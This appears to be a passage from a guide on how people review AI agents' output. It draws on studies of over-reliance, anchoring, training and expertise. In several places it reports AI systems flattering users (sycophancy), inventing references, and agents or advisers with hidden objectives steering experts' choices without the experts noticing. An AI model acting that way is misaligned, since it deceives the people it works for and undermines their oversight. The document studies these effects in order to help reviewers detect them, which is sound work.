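Language models also tend to agree with the user, which researchers call sycophancy. If a manager asks an agent to explain why Supplier A is the best choice, the agent will probably give reasons, even if Supplier B is cheaper and more reliable. The manager may then mistake the answer for independent support. A reviewer who knows this can ask the agent to compare the two suppliers without revealing a preference.

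The abilities of these systems are also uneven. A model may write a sound legal argument and then miscount the items in a list, so we can't assume, as we normally do with people, that one that can do a hard task can do an easier one of the same kind. The arithmetic needs checking even when the difficult parts of a task are done well.

### What advanced knowledge adds

A reviewer with baseline knowledge knows what kinds of error to expect, but not whether a particular figure is wrong. A hospital pharmacist may see at once that a dose is ten times too high for a child. Another reviewer could look the dose up, but has no reason to pick it out from a hundred other numbers. Subject knowledge also helps people notice what is missing. If an agent's summary of a lease leaves out the clause on rent increases, a property lawyer will look for it, but most other readers won't notice the omission because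 the rest of the summary is accurate.

A reviewer needs to know enough about statistics and test design to notice when every number is accurate but the conclusion does not follow. The reviewer has to check what a percentage is a percentage of, and whether the groups in a comparison were similar to begin with. Claims about the agent itself need the same checks, since a vendor's advertised 98% accuracy may have been measured on easier cases than the buyer's.

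The reviewer also needs to know the particular system's record of failure. Nobody can work this out from general expertise, so someone has to collect the record and give it to the reviewer. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a model that hundreds of US hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. The doctors who used it knew medicine, but they saw one alert at a time and could not tell from a single patient how often the model was wrong.

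### Why a little knowledge of AI can mislead

Horowitz and Kahn studied how knowledge of AI affects reliance on it, using a sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries. They expected people who know almost nothing about AI to distrust it, and people who know a little to trust it too much, because they feel they understand it but do not know its limits. They expected people who know a lot to rely on it about as much as it deserves. This pattern resembles the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with little skill overrate themselves.

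Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they saw ten images for seven or ten seconds each, with some features partly or fully hidden. They answered, and in most rounds they then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right. They also measured each person's AI background by combining familiarity (such as having read about AI), experience (such as programming) and two quiz questions.

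The table shows how often, according to their statistical model, people changed their answer after receiving AI advice.

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The pattern fits the theory, but the outcome measure is the switch fraction, which doesn't account for whether the advice was right. Someone who rarely switches may be well calibrated or may be ignoring good advice.

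The evidence about people with a strong AI background is also limited. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16% in the bottom row is calculated from the published coefficients at an index score of 1, but no participant scored above 0.86. At that score, the same curve gives about 19%, close to the 20% for people with the lowest background. The evidence is stronger that people with a moderate background switched about five percentage points more often than people with none. Many office workers who now review an agent's work probably have a moderate background, since they use AI often but have never studied how it fails.

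In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, which teaches all its students about AI. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the image, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public.

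Those percentages include the trials in which the AI was right. For the trials in which it was wrong, the study's statistical model estimates rates of 8.3% and 18.2%, so cadets were still less than half as likely to follow the wrong advice.

Kahn and colleagues also report that the two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. These "rejections" probably include many people who had nothing to change because their first answer was already right, since the number of trials analyzed is about what it would be if every easier round with AI advice were included. If the reported rates are accurate, whatever protected the cadets from wrong advice did not help them accept correct advice.

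Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training caused the difference. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public, so they had more reason to keep their own answers. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries, and the cadets were more likely to be men and to have studied science or engineering.

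The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. However, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice, which counts against the idea that knowledge of AI protected the cadets. They may have taken a military task more seriously. To isolate the effect of training, the academy would have to assign some cadets to the training at random and test everyone at the same time.

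The cadets paid more attention than the public to how much the adviser had been tested. They changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when the survey described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it described the adviser as still undergoing testing. The public changed their answer about equally often in both cases, at 11.7% and 11.4%.

### How much subject expertise helps

In Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment with simulated AI suggestions, experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy ranged from 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists to 45.5% among very experienced ones. An employer who looked only at the cases where the AI was right might conclude that a cheaper, less experienced radiologist would do just as well.

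Experience protected radiologists from the AI's errors mostly late in their careers. When the AI was wrong, moderately experienced radiologists rated 24.8% of the images correctly, only five percentage points more than inexperienced ones. The AI's first ten suggestions were always right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it before the errors began.

Expertise offered more protection against AI errors in a study of skin conditions. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Duhaime and colleagues (2025) tested 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians with an AI that explained its diagnoses. According to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from Xu's own department, Columbia DBMI, explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. The physicians'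 accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than the physicians did.

Xu's explanation is that experts can compare the AI's reasoning with what they already know, while less experienced people may treat the reasoning as further evidence. If this is right, asking an agent to explain its reasoning helps reviewers who know the subject but may mislead those who don't.

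Less experienced people also have the most to gain from AI. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced physicians but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the gain. This is a problem for employers because the staff whose work improves most with AI may also be the least able to notice when it fails.

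The largest study of expertise among agent users is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). It covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, by about 235,000 people. A model rated the user's expertise in each session's task from the transcript. An accountant who had never programmed in Python could still count as an expert if they told the agent exactly which accounting rules a program should enforce and caught a case it mishandled.

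Novices reached "verified success" in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for intermediate users and above. A session counted as a verified success if the model rated the user's goal as achieved and the transcript contained firm evidence of this, such as passing tests. Most of the gain came from basic competence, with little difference between intermediate users and experts. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it 19% of the time, compared with 5–7% for everyone else.

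Job titles mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Knowing what the program should do seems to matter more than programming experience, at least for getting the agent to produce a working program.

These figures have a serious weakness, because a model rated both expertise and success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was whether the user corrected the agent or the agent corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Experts may also run more tests, which makes their successes easier to verify. Anthropic compared sessions that matched on task type, estimated value, month, subject and the user's broad occupation group, but both ratings still came from the same transcript.

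The study also has no data on what happened after each session, so a program with a silent defect (an error that produces no warning and passes the supplied checks) would count as a success. This may be why basic competence looks sufficient here but not in the mammogram experiment. Getting an agent to finish a task is easier than noticing that a plausible result is wrong, and finding defects in code may also require programming skill.

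### Whether training in AI is enough

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial from 2025 that tested whether AI training is enough for people to resist bad advice from AI. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers put serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

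Physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only three cases, so if the groups did equally well on the others, the loss on those three would be about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, but NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians used it.

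In the trial, 20 hours of training did not stop physicians from over-relying on AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial had no untrained group, so we cannot tell whether the course helped. The trained physicians lost 14 points, and untrained physicians might have lost the same or more.

A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians with AI training a similar task, again with errors in three of six recommendations. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light and accuracy rating produced by three other language models. This group scored 7.6 points higher than the physicians who had only the training (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Knowing in general that a model can be wrong had left room for improvement. The ratings of specific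 recommendations probably explain some of the gain, but the trial tested both kinds of cue together, so it cannot show which one helped.

Other studies find benefits from training. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail. Two days later, 76 pupils who had attended and 40 who had not solved six science problems with a chatbot. Half of the suggested prompts left out important information. The workshop group accepted 51.5% of these incomplete prompts, compared with 66.7% for the other group. When pupils accepted one, those in the workshop group asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others.

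The workshop group's final answers were modestly better too. But the school assigned whole classes by timetable, so the classes may have differed in other ways. The workshop also did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources, which is much of what a reviewer does.

Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 274 American adults to play a game about training a language model or watch a video on the history of AI. Each person then talked to an AI that tried to persuade them to give to charity, hand over money for no stated reason, or book a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for people who had played the game, a result that was only just statistically significant.

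People who had played the game were less persuaded by the charity and the hotel, as well as by the request without a reason. The effect may therefore come partly from general suspicion, which would make a reviewer reject more right outputs as well as more wrong ones. There was also slight evidence that the game helped people distinguish between the requests. Among people who paid, those who had played it gave more to the charity than the others did, and less to the AI that gave no reason.

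Training can also change what the AI produces, because people learn to ask better questions. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people solve survival problems by ranking options, first alone and then with an AI assistant. When participants had been trained in prompting, the assistant copied their mistaken rankings less often, but some of their errors still appeared in its advice. A reviewer who has told the agent something false cannot count on a well-worded question to undo the effect.

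People who know more about AI may overrate their own work with it. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with AI. According to PsyPost's *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, participants thought they had answered about 17 correctly, but they averaged closer to 13. People with higher AI literacy were more confident and judged their own scores less accurately.

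That link suggests that confidence is a bad basis for choosing a reviewer, but it is a correlation, so it does not show that teaching people about AI makes them overconfident. In *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, Koch (2026) finds a similar pattern across several areas of research, where AI improves people's work but makes them worse at judging their own performance.

Overconfidence can also cause under-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) reports an experiment with 249 people in which 73% of the least accurate participants overestimated their own performance, compared with 11% of the most accurate. The least accurate participants also relied on the AI too little, which contributed to their poor results. A reviewer who overestimates their own skill may reject good work from an agent. Reviewers may also stop looking for errors if they feel that they and the agent make a good team.

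These studies support short training in AI for everyone who reviews an agent's work. The training seems to change how people question a system, and it takes only two hours. But none of the studies shows that AI training alone lets people find errors in a subject they do not understand.

### One report with four faults

A made-up example shows how the different kinds of knowledge work together. A logistics company asks an agent whether to buy an online safety course for all 700 of its warehouse workers. The agent searches the web, reads the results of a one-year pilot and recommends the course. Its report makes four claims:

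- A 2024 article in a leading safety journal found that courses like this cut injuries by 35%.
- The course costs $40 per worker.
- Of the 400 workers who signed up for the pilot, 12 had an injury that year, a rate of 3%.
- The rate was 8% among the 300 workers who did not sign up, so the course cut injuries by more than 60%.

The article does not exist. Baseline knowledge is enough to catch this error. A reviewer who knows that models invent references will search the journal's archive for the title and find nothing. The price comes from a three-year-old page, and the course now costs $65. A reviewer who checks the dates of important figures will find the new price, which raises the total from $28,000 to $45,500.

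The agent used the wrong denominator for the injury rate. It counted 12 injuries among the 240 workers who finished the course, but divided by the 400 who signed up. The correct rate is 12/240 = 5%. Both 12 and 400 appear in the company's records, so checking them against the records will not reveal the error. The reviewer has to check whether the agent counted injuries among all 400 workers.

After that correction, the course still seems to cut injuries from 8% to 5%. Somebody who knows the warehouse will remember that loaders lift heavy goods and get hurt more often than packers, and that most people who finished the course were packers. A reviewer who knows some statistics will then compare workers who do the same job.

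| Job | Injuries among workers who finished the course | Injuries among workers who did not sign up |
|---|---|---|
| Packing | 8 of 200 (4%) | 4 of 100 (4%) |
| Loading | 4 of 40 (10%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All workers | 12 of 240 (5%) | 24 of 300 (8%) |

The difference disappears because the original comparison was confounded by the type of job, which affected both who finished the course and who got hurt. A reviewer trained in statistics knows to look for such a factor, but knowledge of the warehouse helps them guess which one. The pilot does not prove that the course is useless, because only 40 loaders finished it, few enough that a moderate benefit could easily go unnoticed. The company could find out more by offering the course to a random half of the loaders.

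A reviewer with only baseline knowledge would probably delete the false reference, correct the price and approve the recommendation. The report would be more accurate and look more trustworthy, but the company would still spend $45,500 because of a comparison that shows no benefit. A reviewer who also knew that this agent had confused sign-ups with completions in earlier reports could check the denominator first.

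An employer should test these skills with tasks, because people's ratings of their own skills are unreliable. In the French workshop study, pupils' answers to questionnaires about AI and about awareness of their own thinking did not reliably predict how they used the chatbot or how well they did. The tasks below are suggestions that an employer could adapt to its own work.

| Skill | What it catches | How to test for it |
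|---|---|---|
| Baseline: knowing that models invent facts and sources | Nonexistent articles, and real sources that do not support the claim | Supply ten references, some of them false or irrelevant, and ask which ones support the text |
| Baseline: checking how current a figure is | Old prices, repealed rules and former office-holders | Include an old figure in a report with a recent date |
| Baseline: recognising sycophancy | Advice that repeats the user's own mistake | Show a leading question and its answer, and ask the person to rewrite the question neutrally |
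| Baseline: expecting uneven ability | Simple slips in otherwise impressive work | Put a counting error in a well-argued report |
| Advanced: knowing the subject | Implausible values and missing considerations | Use a past case in which experts agree on what went wrong |
| Advanced: statistics and test design | Wrong denominators, confounded comparisons and samples that are too small | Give accurate figures with a conclusion that does not follow, and ask what is wrong |
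| Advanced: knowing the system's record | Errors that this agent tends to repeat | Ask where the agent usually fails, and compare the answer with its audited errors |

Few people have all of these skills, so it often makes sense to divide a review. In the warehouse example, an assistant could check the references and the price while an analyst and a warehouse manager examine the comparison together. They should first agree who will check what, or each may assume that somebody else has checked the denominator. If nobody in the company knows the subject well enough, the company can pay an outside expert to review the important decisions. If it doesn't, it is safer to limit the agent to work that its own staff can check.

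## Forming your own judgment before the agent gives its view

A reviewer who knows a subject well may still adopt an agent's answer because they read it before thinking about the question. This makes them less likely to notice if the answer is wrong. When the question is a judgment call, they may also mistake the agent's judgment for their own.

### How a first answer shapes the review

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first number or option one sees. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1974 with an experiment in which people watched a rigged wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of the UN's members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one, even though the number was irrelevant to the question. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) points out that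 the same thing happens in meetings. Once somebody has proposed a figure or a solution, colleagues adjust it and argue over details, but they seldom look for a different one.

Psychologists often explain such effects by distinguishing two modes of reasoning. Quick reasoning is effortless, while deliberate reasoning takes concentration and proceeds step by step. If sales rise by 50% and then fall by 50%, the quick answer is that they are back where they started. In fact they have fallen by a quarter, because sales of 100 would rise to 150 and then drop to 75. Psychologists disagree about whether these modes are two separate systems or two ends of a scale, but the distinction is useful to a reviewer either way. A well-written recommendation is easy to accept quickly, and a person who then deliberates may mostly look for reasons to keep it.

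Seeing the agent's answer first also changes which evidence people look for. Suppose an agent recommends rejecting a job applicant because she changes jobs too often. The manager checks her CV, counts four jobs in six years and agrees, without considering whether that is a good reason to reject her. A manager who had read the CV before seeing the recommendation might have asked why she left each job, and learned that two of the employers had gone bankrupt.

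Experience does not reliably prevent anchoring. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed undergraduates and estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but they anchored on the prices as heavily as the undergraduates did. The undergraduates admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and said they had relied on the property and the neighbourhood.

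### Fifty analysts and an agent with a hidden preference

*Who's Aligned to Whom* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomised trial of how an AI agent influences experts' judgment calls. All three researchers are affiliated with Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, the agent they tested. Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the statistics of cause and effect, used Claude Code to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative subsidised an advisory service for farms that chose to join, and each analyst had to recommend either extending it to every farm or ending it. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%.

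Each analyst faced five choices with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists.

| Choice | One option | The other option | Why it can matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per operating cost | Advice may raise both harvests and costs |
| Method of comparison | Compare levels of productivity, adjusting for differences between farms | Compare how much productivity changed in each group ("difference-in-differences") | Farms that joined may have been better from the start |
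| Farms covered | The full membership | Only the enrolled farms | Farms that did not join might benefit less |
| Weighting | Each farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | Small and large farms may respond differently |
| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue | This is the decision the board asked for |

One such choice can matter a lot. Suppose the service raises yields from 5 to 5.3 tonnes per hectare and operating costs from $1,000 to $1,050 per hectare. Yield per hectare rises by 6%, well above the board's threshold, but yield per dollar rises by only about 1%. Both calculations are right, but a cooperative short of land would sensibly prefer the first measure, and one short of cash the second.

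A coin flip determined the agent's lean, the option it would favour, for each analyst and each choice. The agent had hidden instructions to argue for that option honestly, without falsifying data, and to change its view if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know about the leans, and KIberblick reports that none guessed.

On the four analytical decisions, 86% of the analysts' choices matched the option the agent favoured, compared with 50% expected by chance. An option was 72 percentage points more likely to be chosen if the agent favoured it than if the agent favoured the alternative. Unless some analysts deliberately did the opposite of what the agent suggested, about seven in ten of these decisions would have been different if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option.

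KIberblick found that when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched to the agent's side 60% of the time. Disagreement raised the rate of switching by 53 points, so only about 7% must have switched when the agent agreed with them. Having a view therefore gave them limited protection against being swayed. Usually the analyst hadn't stated a view beforehand, because the agent gave its preference first on 77% of the decisions. On 39% of them, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives.

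The agent's lean had a smaller direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). Each person made four analytical decisions but only one recommendation, so the trial was much less able to detect an effect on recommendations. The indirect effect seems to have been large, since the agent's leans on the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. That analysis was exploratory and the sample small, so the 82% figure may not hold up exactly. But the yield example shows how an indirect effect could occur, because an analyst who has accepted a measure of productivity will usually follow the estimate it produces.

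Afterwards, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The repetition is only limited evidence of deference, because anyone who defends a standard method will give the standard reasons. People asked to justify a choice also tend to give reasons without saying where they heard them. Even so, a manager who read these explanations would have seen almost no sign that an agent had shaped the analysis.

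The trial has several limits. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. Nearly a third had no more than two years of professional analysis experience, although IT之家 reports that neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they cannot choose the analysis that gives the best result. Late registration could hardly explain an effect of 72 points, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the smaller effects.

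The researchers also told the agent to take sides, an instruction an ordinary agent would not have. But when they ran it without assigning a side, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. The agent evidently favors some options even without being told to, though it may then argue for them less persistently.

The work was also better with the agent. IT之家 reports that 55% of the analyses done without it (about six of 11) had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it (about three of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. Only 11 people worked without it, and nobody assigned people to the groups at random, so those 11 may have been less skilled or less motivated. The gap is still large enough that an employer who banned the agent to protect analysts' independence might end up with more flawed analyses.

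### Whether following a defensible suggestion is an error

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment in which following the AI was clearly an error. Sabour and colleagues had 233 people rate options in everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden objective to promote a worse option, and they multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight. A researcher could count those choices in the acceptance table from the first section, but the table does not apply to the farming trial because either option there was defensible.

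The analysts have a good defence. Many of them probably had no preference when the agent made its suggestion, and an analyst who is indifferent between two sound methods loses nothing by taking the suggested one. People do the same when an experienced colleague suggests a method. The agent also did not deceive them about the data. The closest analysts came to a plain error was recommending a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. This was 23 points more common when the agent leaned towards that policy, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.110).

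The defence is weaker from the board's point of view. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter, and a board that pays for an expert's judgment assumes this too. In the yield example, the board would receive a confident recommendation to extend the service without learning that an equally reasonable measure supports the opposite recommendation.

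An analyst can therefore accept a defensible option, but it is an error to present the conclusion as if it did not depend on that option. Some choices also belong to the board, not the analyst. Whether to value harvests or savings depends on what the cooperative wants, so letting the agent decide is over-reliance in the second sense of the definition, however good the agent's arguments are. How to weight the farms may also be the board's decision, because the weighting determines whether the members with the largest farms count for more.

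People may be less likely to challenge a suggestion when it comes from an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. Some thought they were talking to a person and others to an AI, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's view. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more. Tomaino attributes this to participants seeing little point in arguing with something whose position they thought was fixed. These were casual opinions, so the effect may be smaller when professionals discuss their own field.

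### When many teams use the same model

One analyst who follows an agent's lean affects one report, but if many teams use the same model, their reports may agree because the model favours the same option each time. Readers may mistake that agreement for independent confirmation.

Suppose ten teams must each choose between two defensible measures and, without an agent, each is equally likely to choose either. The chance that at least eight choose the same one is about 11%. If each team instead follows the same agent's lean 86% of the time, the chance is about 85%. Agreement among eight of the ten teams would then mostly reflect the model they shared, but a reader would naturally take it as strong support for their choice.

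Herdağdelen and colleagues warn of such a false consensus, including in AI safety research, where a model's preferences could influence the checks on that model. If a model's preferences also disadvantage a group of people, every employer who uses the model may repeat the same bias.

There is some evidence that agents vary less than people do. LeCompte's *Differences in AI and Human Financial Research* summarises a comparison of 164 human teams with 158 runs of AI agents based on GPT-5.2. All tested the same six hypotheses on 720 million trades in stock index futures, and the agents' results were less spread out. Such work leaves a lot of room for disagreement. In slides on a similar replication, Yu (2026) counts 1,440 ways to test one hypothesis about market efficiency, which differ in choices such as how to treat extreme values and whether to measure by day or by month.

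A narrower spread can be an improvement if the human teams differed because some of them made mistakes. But if they differed because the question allows several reasonable approaches, readers could see from the spread how uncertain the answer was. Running one agent many times will not recover that information if it makes the same choices in nearly every run.

Using different agents may help an organisation get independent opinions. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research* (Alizadeh et al., 2026) compared two coding agents on the same social science question. One fitted about 55 statistical models per run and the other about 18. When both received a biased prompt, the changes in one agent's decisions were unrelated to those in the other's. Two agents can still lean the same way, so the organisation also needs at least one person to choose an approach before seeing any agent's choice.

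### Writing down an answer first

A reviewer can protect their own judgment in three steps:

1. Before the agent gives a view, record an answer, the main reasons for it and what would change it. "No view yet" is an acceptable answer.
2. Ask the agent for the strongest case for each option, at equal length and without a recommendation.
3. Record the final answer, whether it changed and which argument or piece of evidence changed it.

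The first step works only if the reviewer knows that a choice exists. In the coding sessions Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only about 20% of those on how to do it. Some decisions on how to do the work, such as how to weight the farms, look technical but can change the conclusion. Before the agent starts work, the reviewer can ask it to list such choices without saying which option it prefers. Turner suggests putting this request in a coding agent's standing instructions file, along with a request to explain why a competent analyst might choose differently.

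It is best for users to write their first answer in a private note, outside the conversation. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the user's view before giving their own, which would make the user form one. A private note has the same benefit without inviting sycophancy from the agent.

The equal length in the second step matters because an agent can produce arguments faster than anyone can weigh them. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders, including world championship debaters, in 18,978 conversations. The AI was more persuasive than the experts, apparently because it supplied more information more quickly. Coached experts could match it only when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. A reviewer who receives two pages for one option and two lines for the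 other may choose the first because its case is longer.

An analyst's notes for the farming cooperative might look like this:

| Choice | First answer and reason | Strongest case for another answer | Final answer and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, because farmers usually compare harvests that way | The service raises costs, and the cooperative is short of cash | Changed to yield per dollar, with both results in the report, because the board has to find the money |
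| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences, because the farms that joined were already more productive | There are only two seasons of data from before the service began | Kept, because the two groups changed at a similar rate in those seasons |
| Weighting | No view yet | Equal weights reflect each member's vote, while production weights reflect total sales | Left to the board, with both results in the report |

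An agent can also rerun an analysis quickly, which can make some of these choices less important. The four analytical choices in the trial, with two options each, give 16 combinations. If all 16 estimates are above the board's threshold, nobody needs to spend long deciding which combination is best. If nine are above it and seven below, the board should know that before it votes.

People can still change their minds after writing the notes, and they should if they hear a good argument. But the written record lets a manager see that the analyst switched and judge whether the reason was good.

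### What experiments have found

The evidence for these steps comes from separate experiments, mostly with systems that gave a single piece of advice. Cognitive forcing features are meant to make people think before they can use an AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people made decisions about nutrition. Depending on the version, participants had to answer first, wait for the AI's suggestion or ask to see it. These designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation straight away. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

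*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato et al., 2022) later found a drawback when 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Reviewers can anchor on their own answers too. If the AI is much more accurate than the reviewer, recording an answer first may therefore lead the reviewer to reject more correct answers than wrong ones. This is less of a concern with judgment calls, because there is no single right answer to reject.

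Showing people evidence instead of a verdict is another way to make them think. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, asked 208 online workers to assess an AI's verdicts on factual claims. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict, and some also saw a written explanation. They overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether the AI was right or wrong. Participants who saw an explanation used the documents less, but went back to them if the explanation seemed inadequate.

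The pilot sessions for that experiment may be more useful to someone designing a review. At first, Warren and colleagues asked people whether a claim was true and set no time limit. People often read the documents and ignored the AI. The researchers wanted to study how people use AI advice, so they changed the question to whether to use the AI's prediction or do more research. An organisation that wants independent judgment could instead give the reviewer the original question and the evidence, and hold back the AI's verdict. The researchers made the change after only three people had taken part, so the idea is promising but not established.

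The evidence also has to be close at hand. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people clicked on an AI's sources only 22–28% of the time. Just seeing the links might have reassured them.

Explanations are riskier because they can make a wrong answer more convincing. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. The lay people in the skin-condition study described earlier also became less accurate when a language model explained a wrong diagnosis. An explanation that supports one answer doesn't help the reader compare that answer with another, so it is better to ask for the case for each option.

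All of this takes effort, and people may resist it. In the nutrition experiment, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. An employer who chooses tools by user satisfaction may therefore remove the features that protect people's judgment. People can also be satisfied with bad advice. In the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, 87% and 79% of participants called the two kinds of manipulative adviser helpful in financial decisions.

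Answering first may add little time. The veterinary radiologists who did so took no longer. In the farming trial, people who used the agent finished 25 minutes sooner at the median. If the agent caused that difference, an analyst could spend ten minutes writing down first answers and still finish sooner. When an agent makes hundreds of small decisions, it makes sense to record first answers only for the few that could change the outcome.

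Advice is hardest to time when the work happens live, as in a medical consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an AI that listens while a doctor talks to a patient. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the system. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In the assisted consultations, the AI displayed possible diagnoses and suggested questions throughout.

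With the AI, doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three best guesses 74.6% of the time, compared with 62.3% without it. When the AI's main suggestion was wrong, they gave the same wrong diagnosis in 55.8% of consultations. The researchers also generated suggestions during the unassisted consultations but hid them from the doctors, who still made the same mistake in 38.8% of the consultations where the AI was wrong. Most of the agreement with wrong suggestions might therefore have happened anyway, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Consultations with the AI took 10.7% longer on average.

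The experiment compared having the AI with not having it, so it can't show whether doctors would do better if the advice came later. Early advice can prompt a doctor to ask about a symptom while the patient is still there. But it can also lead the doctor to stop asking about other conditions, and the record will then contain no evidence for them. One design worth testing would show suggested questions from the start but hide the AI's diagnoses until the doctor had entered their own, while there was still time to ask the patient more.

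## Checking finished work for errors

A reviewer who has recorded their own answer can compare it with the agent's and check most carefully where the two differ. Often, though, the report reads well or the program runs with no visible sign of error, and the reviewer still has to decide how closely to check it.

### What reviewers do when nothing looks wrong

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others, it failed the tests supplied with the task, and a comment explained the problem. In the last two, the code had a defect that the supplied tests did not reveal. The researchers warned everyone in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

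Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome. When they missed one, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. They were only slightly more confident about code they had fixed, so a manager could not have used their confidence to tell which code was still wrong.

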